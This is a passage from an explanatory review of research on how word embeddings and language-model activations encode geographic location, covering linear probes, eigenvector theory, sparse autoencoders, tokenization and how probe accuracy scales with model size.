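so for fast waves, doubling the frequency cuts the eigenvalue to about a quarter. On a square map with the same kind of decline, the first two eigenvectors are typically gradients at right angles to each other, much like latitude and longitude. The next ones are shaped like saddles and mounds.

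These extra waves bend the map, so the vectors for the four towns form a U even though the towns lie on a straight line. With each eigenvector scaled as in a word vector, the first two coordinates are (0.63, 0.38) for A, (0.32, −0.38) for B, (−0.32, −0.38) for C and (−0.63, 0.38) for D. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derives this shape from an exponential decline in similarity and finds it in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives. The curve arises from ordered data in general and is not specific to geography.

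In two dimensions the result is a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues computed one for a square grid, and it reproduced the centre accurately but distorted the edges. This kind of curvature can make a linear probe fail a test on a held-out region.

### Decoding error and the number of components

The waves explain why a linear probe works. A coordinate such as latitude rises steadily across the map, and a sum of sine waves can approximate a steady rise. The more waves the probe has, the better the approximation. Karkada and colleagues put an upper limit on the remaining error when the probe uses the top r components of the vectors, for places spread over D dimensions:

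ε²(r) ≤ (6/π²) / [ (r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2 ]

Here ε² is the squared error divided by the variance of the true positions, and V is the volume of a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions (π for a flat map). As r grows, the limit falls in proportion to r^(−1/D).

A map has two dimensions (D = 2), so halving the limit on squared error takes about four times as many components. The limit is 12% of the variance with 100 components and 6% with 400. Halving the error in kilometres takes about sixteen times as many components, because distance goes with the square root of squared error. Recovering a rough location therefore takes far fewer components than recovering a precise one, which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can still decode coordinates from a small number of leading components.

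The limit is probably pessimistic for real regions. The proof is for a grid that wraps around, where the coordinate must jump from its highest value back to its lowest, as longitude does at 180°, and sine waves approximate a jump poorly. On the four-town line, which has no jump, one component leaves an error of only 2%.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on years, which are one-dimensional, rather than on places. In each of 100 trials, they trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on the rest. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years, because the probe could then fit the training set perfectly by chance. A ridge penalty removed this spike.

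### The 48 contiguous states

The main geographic test uses the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues built a table in which the association between two states is 10 · exp(−d/20), where d is the distance between their centres in degrees, with longitude scaled down to suit the latitude of the United States. The centres are unevenly spaced, so no formula gives the table's eigenvectors, and the researchers computed them numerically. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye, but report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on either.

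They compared these patterns with the leading components of three sets of vectors:

- word vectors that they had computed from English Wikipedia
- vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns a sentence into a single vector
- activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters

For both models, the input was "The location of the US state", followed by the state's name. In all three sets, the leading components changed gradually across the country, broadly as the theory predicts. The match was better for word vectors with fewer dimensions.

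This is suggestive, but the researchers judged the match by looking at coloured maps, not with a statistic. They also left out the first component for Gemma 2 2B because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest. The prompt mentions location, which may have made geography more prominent than it would be in ordinary text. The full tables of similarity between states also contained other signals, although geography was dominant.

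Regional association would also produce a broad gradient. Suppose towns A and B are in one country and C and D in another, with an association of 0.5 within each country and 0.25 between them, regardless of distance. The leading eigenvector is then (1, 1, −1, −1). Its eigenvalue is again 1, and it still correlates at 0.89 with the towns' positions, even though it doesn't encode the towns' order within either country. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) develops this kind of case, with association depending on distance along the branches of a tree. Countries, provinces and towns form such a tree. Leading components alone are therefore a poor way to distinguish the effect of distance from that of region. Whether a statistical origin rules out a map is a separate question that needs controls.

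### Why the geometry survives deletion

Many pairs of towns never appear together in a text, so a theory that relied on direct co-occurrence would be fragile. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the geometry depends on direct co-occurrence by using the months of the year, whose word vectors form a circle in calendar order. They took the M* matrix for 25,000 words of Wikipedia and set every month–month entry to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the altered matrix still put the months in a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between these vectors closely matched the deleted associations. The researchers left "May" out when finding the plane of the circle because the word is also a verb.

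The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a preferred time of year, tᵢ, and letting its probability vary around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year makes the association between any two of them depend only on the gap between their preferred times. The symmetry is then a consequence of the model instead of an assumption.

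The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month–month entries changes only 12 × 12 = 144 cells, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely change. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

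Similarly, word vectors can still complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" when trained without any sentence that contains both words of a pair such as king and queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses vocabularies in which words differ on several yes-or-no attributes, and finds that single attributes account for the leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues combine the two models and show that the seasonal waves and the attributes occupy separate eigenvectors, so neither disturbs the other.

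For geography, they argue only by analogy, and they did not repeat the deletion with place names. The analogy is plausible because, as Barenholtz notes, places in one region are likely to share words for language, culture and weather. These words could play the same role for towns as "ski" and "beach" do for months. Suppose the four towns run from south to north and have zero association with one another, but "reindeer" has associations of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with them. The leading eigenvector then gives the towns values in the proportion −3 : −1 : 1 : 3, which is their correct layout. Latent semantic analysis relies on the same kind of indirect link.

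Regional vocabulary varies less regularly than seasonal vocabulary. A text's whole vocabulary can follow the single cycle of the seasons, whereas words like "baguette" or "Bundestag" are tied to one country or language and don't become steadily more or less common with latitude. If most geographic words behave like "Bundestag", the geometry that remains after co-occurrences are deleted would separate countries well but order the towns within them poorly. An experiment could test this by deleting all co-occurrences between towns in the same country.

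### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover word-embedding models, which learn only from pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues expect the results to extend to language models because other research has found that these models learn simple correlations between words before more complicated ones. Gemma 2 2B has similar patterns, which is consistent with this but does not establish that pairwise statistics caused them. A language model could also learn locations from the meaning of sentences such as "Lille is north of Paris".

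The theory simplifies even for word vectors. The basic version assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues give a version that allows for this, and report that the predicted shapes are correct but the predicted sizes of the waves are often wrong. Real text also breaks the symmetry. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve formed by the years has kinks at those dates. Capitals and borders could well distort a map in the same way. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found places were more likely to co-occur in news articles if they had the same administrative rank or if one contained the other, and neither relation depends on distance alone.

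The largest gap in this theory is that it gives each word one fixed vector, so it cannot explain how context changes a word's representation. When Gemma 2 2B receives "May" alone, the word's activation lies away from the circle of months at every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", its activation moves through the layers towards its proper place on the circle. The same problem arises for ambiguous place names such as "Georgia".

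## Decoding latitude and longitude from language model activations

In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark extended the search for coordinates from word vectors to the activations of large language models. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, covered tens of thousands of places, many far more obscure than the cities in earlier studies. Later researchers have reused its method and data.

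### Three sets of places

The world set has 39,585 names. Gurnee and Tegmark searched DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, for populated places, natural features and structures such as buildings. They kept those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough test of whether a language model was likely to know the place.

The US set has 29,997 names of places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. It combines the American structures and natural features from the world set with colleges, cities, counties and zip codes. Some names are shared by many places, such as Washington, which is the name of 31 counties. When several cities or counties shared a name, the researchers kept the largest only if it had at least twice the population of the second largest. They also dropped cities with fewer than 500 people.

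The New York City set has 19,838 names from the city government's list of points of interest, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Most would be unfamiliar to people outside the city.

The world dataset overrepresents English-speaking countries because it comes from English Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed, for instance, that it has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe could gain accuracy by shifting its predicted location for anything called a station towards Britain.

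### Accuracy on Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names through three sizes of Llama-2 and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. These are the R² scores on test places at 60% of each model's depth, for the ridge probe and for a small neural network:

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
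| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-7B | Network | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Ridge | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-13B | Network | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Ridge | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B | Network | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a share of the spread of the true positions. For the ridge probe on Llama-2-70B, this is roughly 30% for the world, 37% for the United States and 80% for New York. Predicting the average position for every place would give 100%, so the New York probe is only slightly better.

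Much more capable models have since replaced Llama-2, so these scores are now a historical baseline. Later studies have decoded locations from newer open models, but most used different targets or error measures, so their results cannot be ranked against the Llama-2 scores.

Part of the accuracy may come from the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates without a language model, by training several kinds of regression on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The best regression reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. Spelling probably helps because many name endings are regional. About a quarter of the world names also came with a state or province, which remains in rewritten names like "Iowa's Dallas County".

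On the world set, spelling does about as well as the static word vectors that Barenholtz tested. Garg treats the spelling score as a floor and measures how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

share = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Llama-2-70B on the world set, this is (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. The lowest figure for the world and US sets is 63%, for Llama-2-7B on US places. Llama-2 activations therefore contain much information about location that is not in the spelling.

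For New York, by contrast, the floor of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the score for Llama-2-70B and lies above the score for Llama-2-7B. Borough names and numbers in the strings could account for both models' scores. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the 70B model's relatively good result on New York as a hint that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. That may still happen, but the Llama-2 scores are not evidence for it. They don't rule out some knowledge of the city either, since the activations could hold different information from the spelling. Checking whether adding the activations to the spelling counts improves predictions would settle this.

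### Is the encoding linear?

The network in the table has one layer of 256 hidden units and computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the activations held locations in a form that a weighted sum could not read, the network should do much better than the ridge probe. It never gained more than about 0.02, and it did worse on New York with all three models. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the representation is linear, or at least that a linear probe can decode it.

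The weaker wording is safer because the network outperformed the ridge probe on the world set with every model. With Llama-2-70B, it explained about a sixth of the variance that the ridge probe missed. A gently curved map or the jump in longitude at 180° could produce this difference.

### Fewer components

A ridge probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, so it could memorise details of the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore repeated the experiment with probes trained on only the k largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This reduced the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

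These probes could put places in roughly the right order with few components. As components were added, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R² did. Gurnee and Tegmark argue that location must account for a substantial part of the variation between activations, since it shows up in the top dozen components. They think the probe needs the extra components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. The first few components mostly separated kinds of place, such as cities and natural features.

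This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it is not evidence for internal coordinates over regional association. Texts about Japan and texts about Brazil differ so much that regional differences should also be among the largest components. Sorting places by continent alone would give a fairly high rank correlation for longitude.

### From towns to lakes and buildings

A latitude probe could succeed by adding up unrelated directions, one for the latitudes of cities and another for the latitudes of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed every place of one kind from the training set and tested the probe on that kind. The results for Llama-2-70B, as average proximity errors, were:

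| Set | Kind included in training | Kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The probe is less accurate on a kind of place it was not trained on but still works, so much of the information it uses must be common to different kinds. Leaving whole countries out of the training data reduced accuracy more.

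The researchers never left out a kind of place that made up most of a dataset, so the probe for the world dataset always trained on towns and cities. The test therefore shows that directions learned largely from towns also work for lakes and buildings, but the researchers did not test whether directions learned from lakes and buildings work for towns. Regional association would also produce some transfer, because a lake and a town in Finland share Finnish associations.

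### A globe as the target

The researchers chose to predict latitude and longitude, but other targets also work. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reused Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer open model from Meta. The linear probes predicted each place's x, y and z position on a globe from activations 70% of the way through the model.

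On test places, the probe's predictions were off by an average of 535 miles (861 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not correctly name their country, so the probe was tested only on places the model knew reasonably well.

Predicting x, y and z positions on a globe avoids the jump in longitude at 180° and gives a kilometre the same weight in Norway as in Kenya. Success at this does not show that the model contains a globe, because x, y and z all change gradually across the Earth's surface, as latitude and longitude do away from the 180° line. If the activations contain enough gradually changing patterns, a linear probe can combine them to predict either set of coordinates. A commenter on the post, gabrielrecc, suspected that very simple models of word association would give similar results.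 Konkol and colleagues had predicted x, y and z from static word vectors in 2017, although with larger errors and on different places.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares targets more directly. It calculates distances between cities from their latitudes and longitudes under several assumed geometries, then tries to reproduce each set of distances from the activations. For prompts that mentioned cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than the alternatives, including a cylinder. This suggests that a globe describes the activations better than a flat map does, but the researcher still supplies the distances.

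### Does longitude form a loop?

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the loop in longitude without training a probe. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one output vector, and needed no access to the models' internal layers. The method starts from a few pairs of places at opposite ends of a scale, such as far east and far west. Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair and adding up the differences gives an axis:

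d = Σ (vector of eastern place − vector of western place)

The cosine between d and any other place's vector then gives that place's position on the axis. For a set of famous places embedded with Google's text-embedding-004, positions computed from only two pairs correlated with the true values at 0.94 for longitude and 0.80 for latitude. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

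Longitude forms a loop, which a single axis cannot represent, so Feuerstein and colleagues divided well-known cities into three arcs and ranked the cities within each arc separately. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of city pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. τ was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The last arc crosses the 180° line, and the researchers took its high score as a sign that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude".

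The evidence for a loop is weak, because three separate rankings don't have to join into a circle. The last arc, across the Pacific, is also easier to rank than it looks, because the input included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and few large cities are in the middle of the ocean. If half the cities lay on each side, an axis that only separated the two sides would give a τ of 0.5, even if the order within each side were random.

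A better test would be to look for the same two directions that give the sine and cosine of longitude for all cities. The globe probe comes close, because its x and y values depend on the cosine and sine of longitude. Its success shows that a linear probe can decode longitude without a break at 180°, at least when the training data contain the loop.

### Stars and constellations

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) used linear probes to decode positions in the night sky from the activations of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Mistral Large 2. The prompts named a star or constellation and asked what was close to it in the sky, without mentioning coordinates. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12° and 21°, or about 1,300 to 2,300 km on the Earth's surface. The position information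 was in roughly the top eight principal components, although asking about closeness may have made it more prominent.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) explains this sphere by extending the symmetry argument of Karkada and colleagues. The extended argument assumes that the association between two objects on a sphere stays the same when the whole sphere rotates, so it can depend only on the angle between them. The paper checked this on the activations of Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations, and found that the similarity between two objects' activations was a function of the true angle between the objects.

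The theory predicts patterns called spherical harmonics instead of sine waves. The simplest ones that vary across the sphere are the x, y and z coordinates, which gives a theoretical reason to prefer these coordinates as the decoding target when the places cover the whole Earth. National vocabulary cannot explain the result for the sky, which has no countries, but constellations may play a similar role. For example, texts about Betelgeuse and Rigel both mention Orion.

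### Probes for direction, distance and borders

Probes can also target spatial properties other than location. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) wrote questions about relations between 506 electoral wards in English metropolitan districts, such as whether Prescot is west of Todmorden. The questions covered direction, distance and topology, which here means whether one area borders or lies within another. They then used a linear classifier to identify which of these concepts, or which combination of them, a question was about, based on a model's activations averaged over the question.

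For the Llama and Qwen models, the classifier was right 99.95% to 99.98% of the time on a random split and about 76% of the time on questions about a region absent from its training set. It was right 80% to 83% of the time when tested on words withheld from training, for instance when it was trained on "north" and "south" and tested on "east" and "west".

These numbers are weak evidence of geographic knowledge, because the question contains the words that give away the answer. The classifier can recognise "west of" without any information about where Prescot is. Under standard prompting, the same models answered the yes/no questions correctly only 48% to 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The study does show that the activations for "north" and "east" have something in common, as one would expect of related words.

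Three Mistral models did much worse, scoring 53% to 58% on the random split. Radouane and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for abstraction in the Mistral architecture. A problem with fitting the classifier seems at least as likely, since the classifier failed to detect words that were plainly there. Other researchers have found clear spatial patterns in Mistral models, for both the sky and towns.

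### Spatial autocorrelation

The work on towns comes from De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They borrowed a tool from geography that needs no coordinate probe. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, as they do for rainfall or house prices. The usual measure is Moran's I:

I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) · Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

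Here xᵢ is the value at place i, and x̄ is the average over all n places. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. If four towns in a row have the values 3, 2, −2 and −3, then I is 0.41, because neighbours are mostly alike. Reordering the values as 3, −3, 2, −2 changes I to −0.97.

De Sabbata and colleagues took 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York and three nearby states. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each place's name with its state, Italian province or UK country, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. This gave 4,096 numbers per place at each of three layers. They then calculated Moran's I separately for each of the 12,288 numbers, and 1,841 of them (15%) had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3.

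Some of these patterns result from the wording of the prompts. Every Welsh prompt contained the word "Wales", and the average includes the activation for that word, so the averages for Welsh towns were bound to be similar. The more interesting patterns did not follow the regions named in the prompts. One number rose steadily from the north of Italy to the south, although the prompts named only provinces. This number might still not be a coordinate, because the names of southern provinces could share associations with the south.

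The same number was also high for the state of New York and for Northern Ireland, which have no obvious connection to southern Italy. Researchers attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which a model stores more properties than it has numbers in its activations, so each number contributes to several unrelated properties.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's activation into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately, and its design keeps most features at zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing. De Sabbata and colleagues trained one that turned 4,096 numbers from the model's middle layer into 32,768 features, of which at most 2,048 could be nonzero at once.

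One feature picked out southern Italy, which no prompt had mentioned, and another responded to large cities such as London, Milan and New York. Some features were still mixed, such as one with high activations around both Venice and Liverpool.

Only 67 features, or 0.2%, passed the test for spatial autocorrelation. De Sabbata and colleagues take this to mean that geographical information is sparse and diffuse in the model. But 99.53% of the features were zero for every place, and more than 40% of the remaining 154 or so passed the test, so spatial patterns were common among the active features. Having so few active features is also a problem, because an autoencoder that uses about 154 features to rebuild 4,096 numbers has hardly separated those numbers into finer parts. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

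### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models naturally store location as a "discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than as latitude and longitude. A model would have directions for a set of reference points, at scales from continents down to neighbourhoods, and would represent each place as a weighted sum of the nearest points at every scale. Larger models would have more points and finer scales.

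A linear probe could easily read latitude from such a mesh of reference points. For example, suppose a model represents a town at 43° north as 0.7 of a reference point at 40° and 0.3 of another at 50°. If the probe gives those two directions weights of 40 and 50, its estimate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43. With plain country labels, every town in a country would get the same latitude. A mesh lets position vary within a country, even though it has no single direction for north.

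The most relevant test is by Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, but Modell's method learns the target along with the weights. It looks for a smooth function f of a place's true position z that a linear probe can predict as well as possible from the activation x, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties on large weights and on roughness of f

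The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The method then searches for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Modell applied this to 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's US places and the activations of Llama-2-7B. The best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Three functions stood out, but the probe could also predict many weaker ones on test places. A linear probe can therefore read more spatial information than latitude and longitude. Modell then recombined the top 32 functions with Varimax, a standard method that looks for combinations close to zero in most places. Many of these combinations were each concentrated on a single US state.

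State-sized patches are what a mesh would look like at one scale. Unfortunately, smooth waves can be recombined into patches too. In the earlier example of four towns on a line, the eigenvectors were waves across the whole map, but the sum

0.25 + (0.4 × first) + (0.25 × second) + (0.2 × third)

is 1 for town A and 0 for the other three. Varimax favours patches by design, so finding them does not show that the model itself stores location in patches. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts waves, and both descriptions can fit the same activations. Patches that followed state borders closely would be more consistent with labels for states than with either.

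The southern Italy feature is slightly better evidence for a mesh because the sparse autoencoder received no coordinates, but sparse autoencoders also favour features that are zero almost everywhere. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents, with cities and countries in separate areas of a plot. This fits a hierarchical representation with several levels, but the prompts labelled each name as a city, country or continent. The study also did not test whether a city is a weighted sum of nearby points.

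Changing the activations could show whether the model uses a mesh of local components or slow waves. Altering one local component should change the model's answers only about nearby places, while altering a slow wave should shift places across the whole map. Modell changed the model's answers by altering activations, but only for the release dates of songs, films and books.

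## How decoded coordinates vary with layer, model size and prompt

The Llama-2 scores come from one layer in each model and from place names with little text around them. A linear probe's accuracy in decoding coordinates depends on the layer probed, the model's size and training, and the words before the place name.

### From the input to the middle layers

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six open Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As with Llama-2, accuracy generally rose until about halfway through the layers and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues saw a similar curve in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa-v2, where the probe improved little after layer 12 of 24.

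Gurnee and Tegmark's curves start at layer 1, so they leave out the input. Barenholtz repeated the experiment on two of the models with layer 0 included. These are the R² scores for latitude and longitude on test places:

| What the probe reads | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 0 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
| Average of all the name's tokens, layer 0 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
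| Last token, layer 24 of 32 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

At layer 0 the network has not yet combined information across tokens, so a probe on the last token can use only the final piece of most names. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into more than one token, and the median name has three. The final piece still accounts for about half the variance, roughly as much as static word vectors do, presumably because endings like "shire" and "grad" are regional. The rest of the accuracy comes from processing inside the network.

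### Joining the pieces of a name

A model that receives "Calgary" as the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary" has to combine them before it can retrieve anything about the city. Researchers call this step detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

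*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured how early in the layers a whole word becomes readable. The researchers took multi-token words from Wikipedia text, saved the last token's activation at each layer of Llama-2-7B, and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, it failed with activations from every layer, which may mean that the model does not store those words as units. These words probably include obscure place names.

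In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified which parts of Llama-2-7B join a word's tokens. They split words that the model normally reads as one token, then compared the activations for the split and intact versions near the end of the network. The two activations were nearly the same for "poor" split into "po" and "or" (a cosine similarity of 0.91), but not for "error" split into "err" and "or" (0.48).

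The researchers then copied single components from the successful run into the failed one and checked how close the activation came to "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the same attention output closed only 1%, while copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention evidently passes the identity of the earlier piece to the last token, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. In words of up to six pieces, the middle pieces relayed the signal.

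The twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied joined the tokens of a split word mostly within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. The study's method compares a split word with its single-token version, so it excludes names that the tokenizer always splits, such as "Calgary" in Llama-2. Models probably join such names in the same way, but a name of several words, like "Lake Geneva", could take more layers.

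Joining therefore seems to finish well before the coordinates stop improving. In Llama-2-7B, most words are readable by layer 7, but the coordinate probe keeps gaining accuracy until about layer 16. This gain probably comes from retrieval. Feucht and colleagues review several studies in which a model collects facts about a thing at the last token of its name. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities through four larger models and also found two stages. Activations at the name mattered in the middle layers, perhaps because the model was working out which place the name referred to. Later activations mattered when the model recalled the fact.

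Barenholtz reaches a similar conclusion from the averages in the table. Giving the probe all of a name's pieces raises R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, so having just the last piece at layer 0 cannot explain most of the later gain. But an average is a poor substitute for a joined name because it discards the order of the pieces, so joining them could still account for some of the gain.

### Model size and training data

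Coordinates decoded from larger models were more accurate in both model families that Gurnee and Tegmark tested. The effect was modest among the Llama-2 models, where a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the unexplained variance on the world dataset from about 12% to 9%.

The gap between the Llama-2 and Pythia families was much more striking. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that training data explains it, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. This is plausible because the largest Pythia model is almost the same size as Llama-2-7B. But the families also differ in their tokenizers and training texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

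The widest survey of sizes is *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot. They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?" for the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set, and fitted a ridge probe to the activation at the last token of the name. The survey covered two kinds of model:

- decoders, which read from left to right: GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT
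- encoders, which see the text on both sides of a word: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual XLM-R

R² rose steadily with model size regardless of architecture, and even tiny models produced recognisable world maps. The last layer was usually the best. This is compatible with a plateau, because when the curve is nearly flat, small differences determine which layer is best.

Encoders did about as well as decoders of similar size. BERT did unexpectedly well, with the 336-million-parameter BERT-Large matching the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. One possible reason is that Wikipedia makes up much of BERT's training text and is also the source of the place names.

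The multilingual models did worse than their counterparts, XLM-R clearly and mGPT slightly, although their training texts probably covered more of the world. They divide the same number of parameters among many languages, and the test used English questions and names from English Wikipedia. A test with local names might have favoured them more.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues doubled each activation's length by joining it to a copy of itself. The scores fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that length alone was not the cause.

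This control is weaker than it looks. Doubling the activation could hardly have raised the score, because fitting a ridge probe to two copies is mathematically the same as fitting it to one copy with half the penalty. A longer activation might raise the score by giving the probe more distinct numbers to combine, which copying does not do. Barenholtz's comparison addresses this better by reducing every activation to its 300 largest principal components. R² for latitude and longitude was then 0.86 and 0.87 for Llama-2-7B, against 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia-2.8B. The gap between the models hardly changed, so the length of the activations does not explain it.

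Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model from January 2025. They trained the probe on 100 of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France and tested it on the other 900, using only the final layer's activations. Accuracy tended to rise with model size across models of 500 million to 32 billion parameters.

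The models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were an exception to the trend: their coordinates could be decoded no more accurately than those of models with 7 or 14 billion. Decoupes and Guille ran these larger models only in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, because the full versions were too big for their hardware. The same compression also made coordinates harder to decode in smaller models, so these results are not evidence that increasing model size stops helping.

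In the Llama family, coordinates were easier to decode from the original models than from the versions trained further to follow instructions. Decoupes and Guille point out that this training could have either removed geographical information or left it in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

### Errors by country and continent

Godey and colleagues also asked whether larger models distribute their errors more evenly over the world. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For N countries with average errors x₁ to x_N, it is

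G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (N · Σxᵢ)

where the sum on top counts each pair of countries once. G is 0 if every country has the same error, and it approaches 1 if one country out of many has all of it. With four countries whose errors are 1, 1, 1 and 5, three pairs differ by 4 and the others do not differ, so G is 12 / (4 × 8), or 0.375.

As the Pythia models increased in size, their error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not narrow significantly, and the Gini coefficient rose. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. This is true only in a relative sense, because the coefficient depends on the ratios between errors. For example, if a larger model reduces the error from 100 to 40 in one country and from 200 to 120 in another, the gap shrinks from 100 to 80, but the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

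A map of the errors for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model showed the worst results in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and the best around the latitudes of Europe and North America. To look for causes, the researchers correlated the error for each place with several other quantities:

- **Latitude.** Southern places had larger errors, though this correlation weakened as models grew.
- **Population.** The number of people living in a place had no correlation with its error.
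- **Mentions of the country.** Places in frequently mentioned countries had smaller errors. The correlation was mild, and not statistically significant for the smallest model.

Godey and colleagues counted mentions of countries in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They counted country names instead of place names because many place names have other meanings. A search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would also find the English word "fully".

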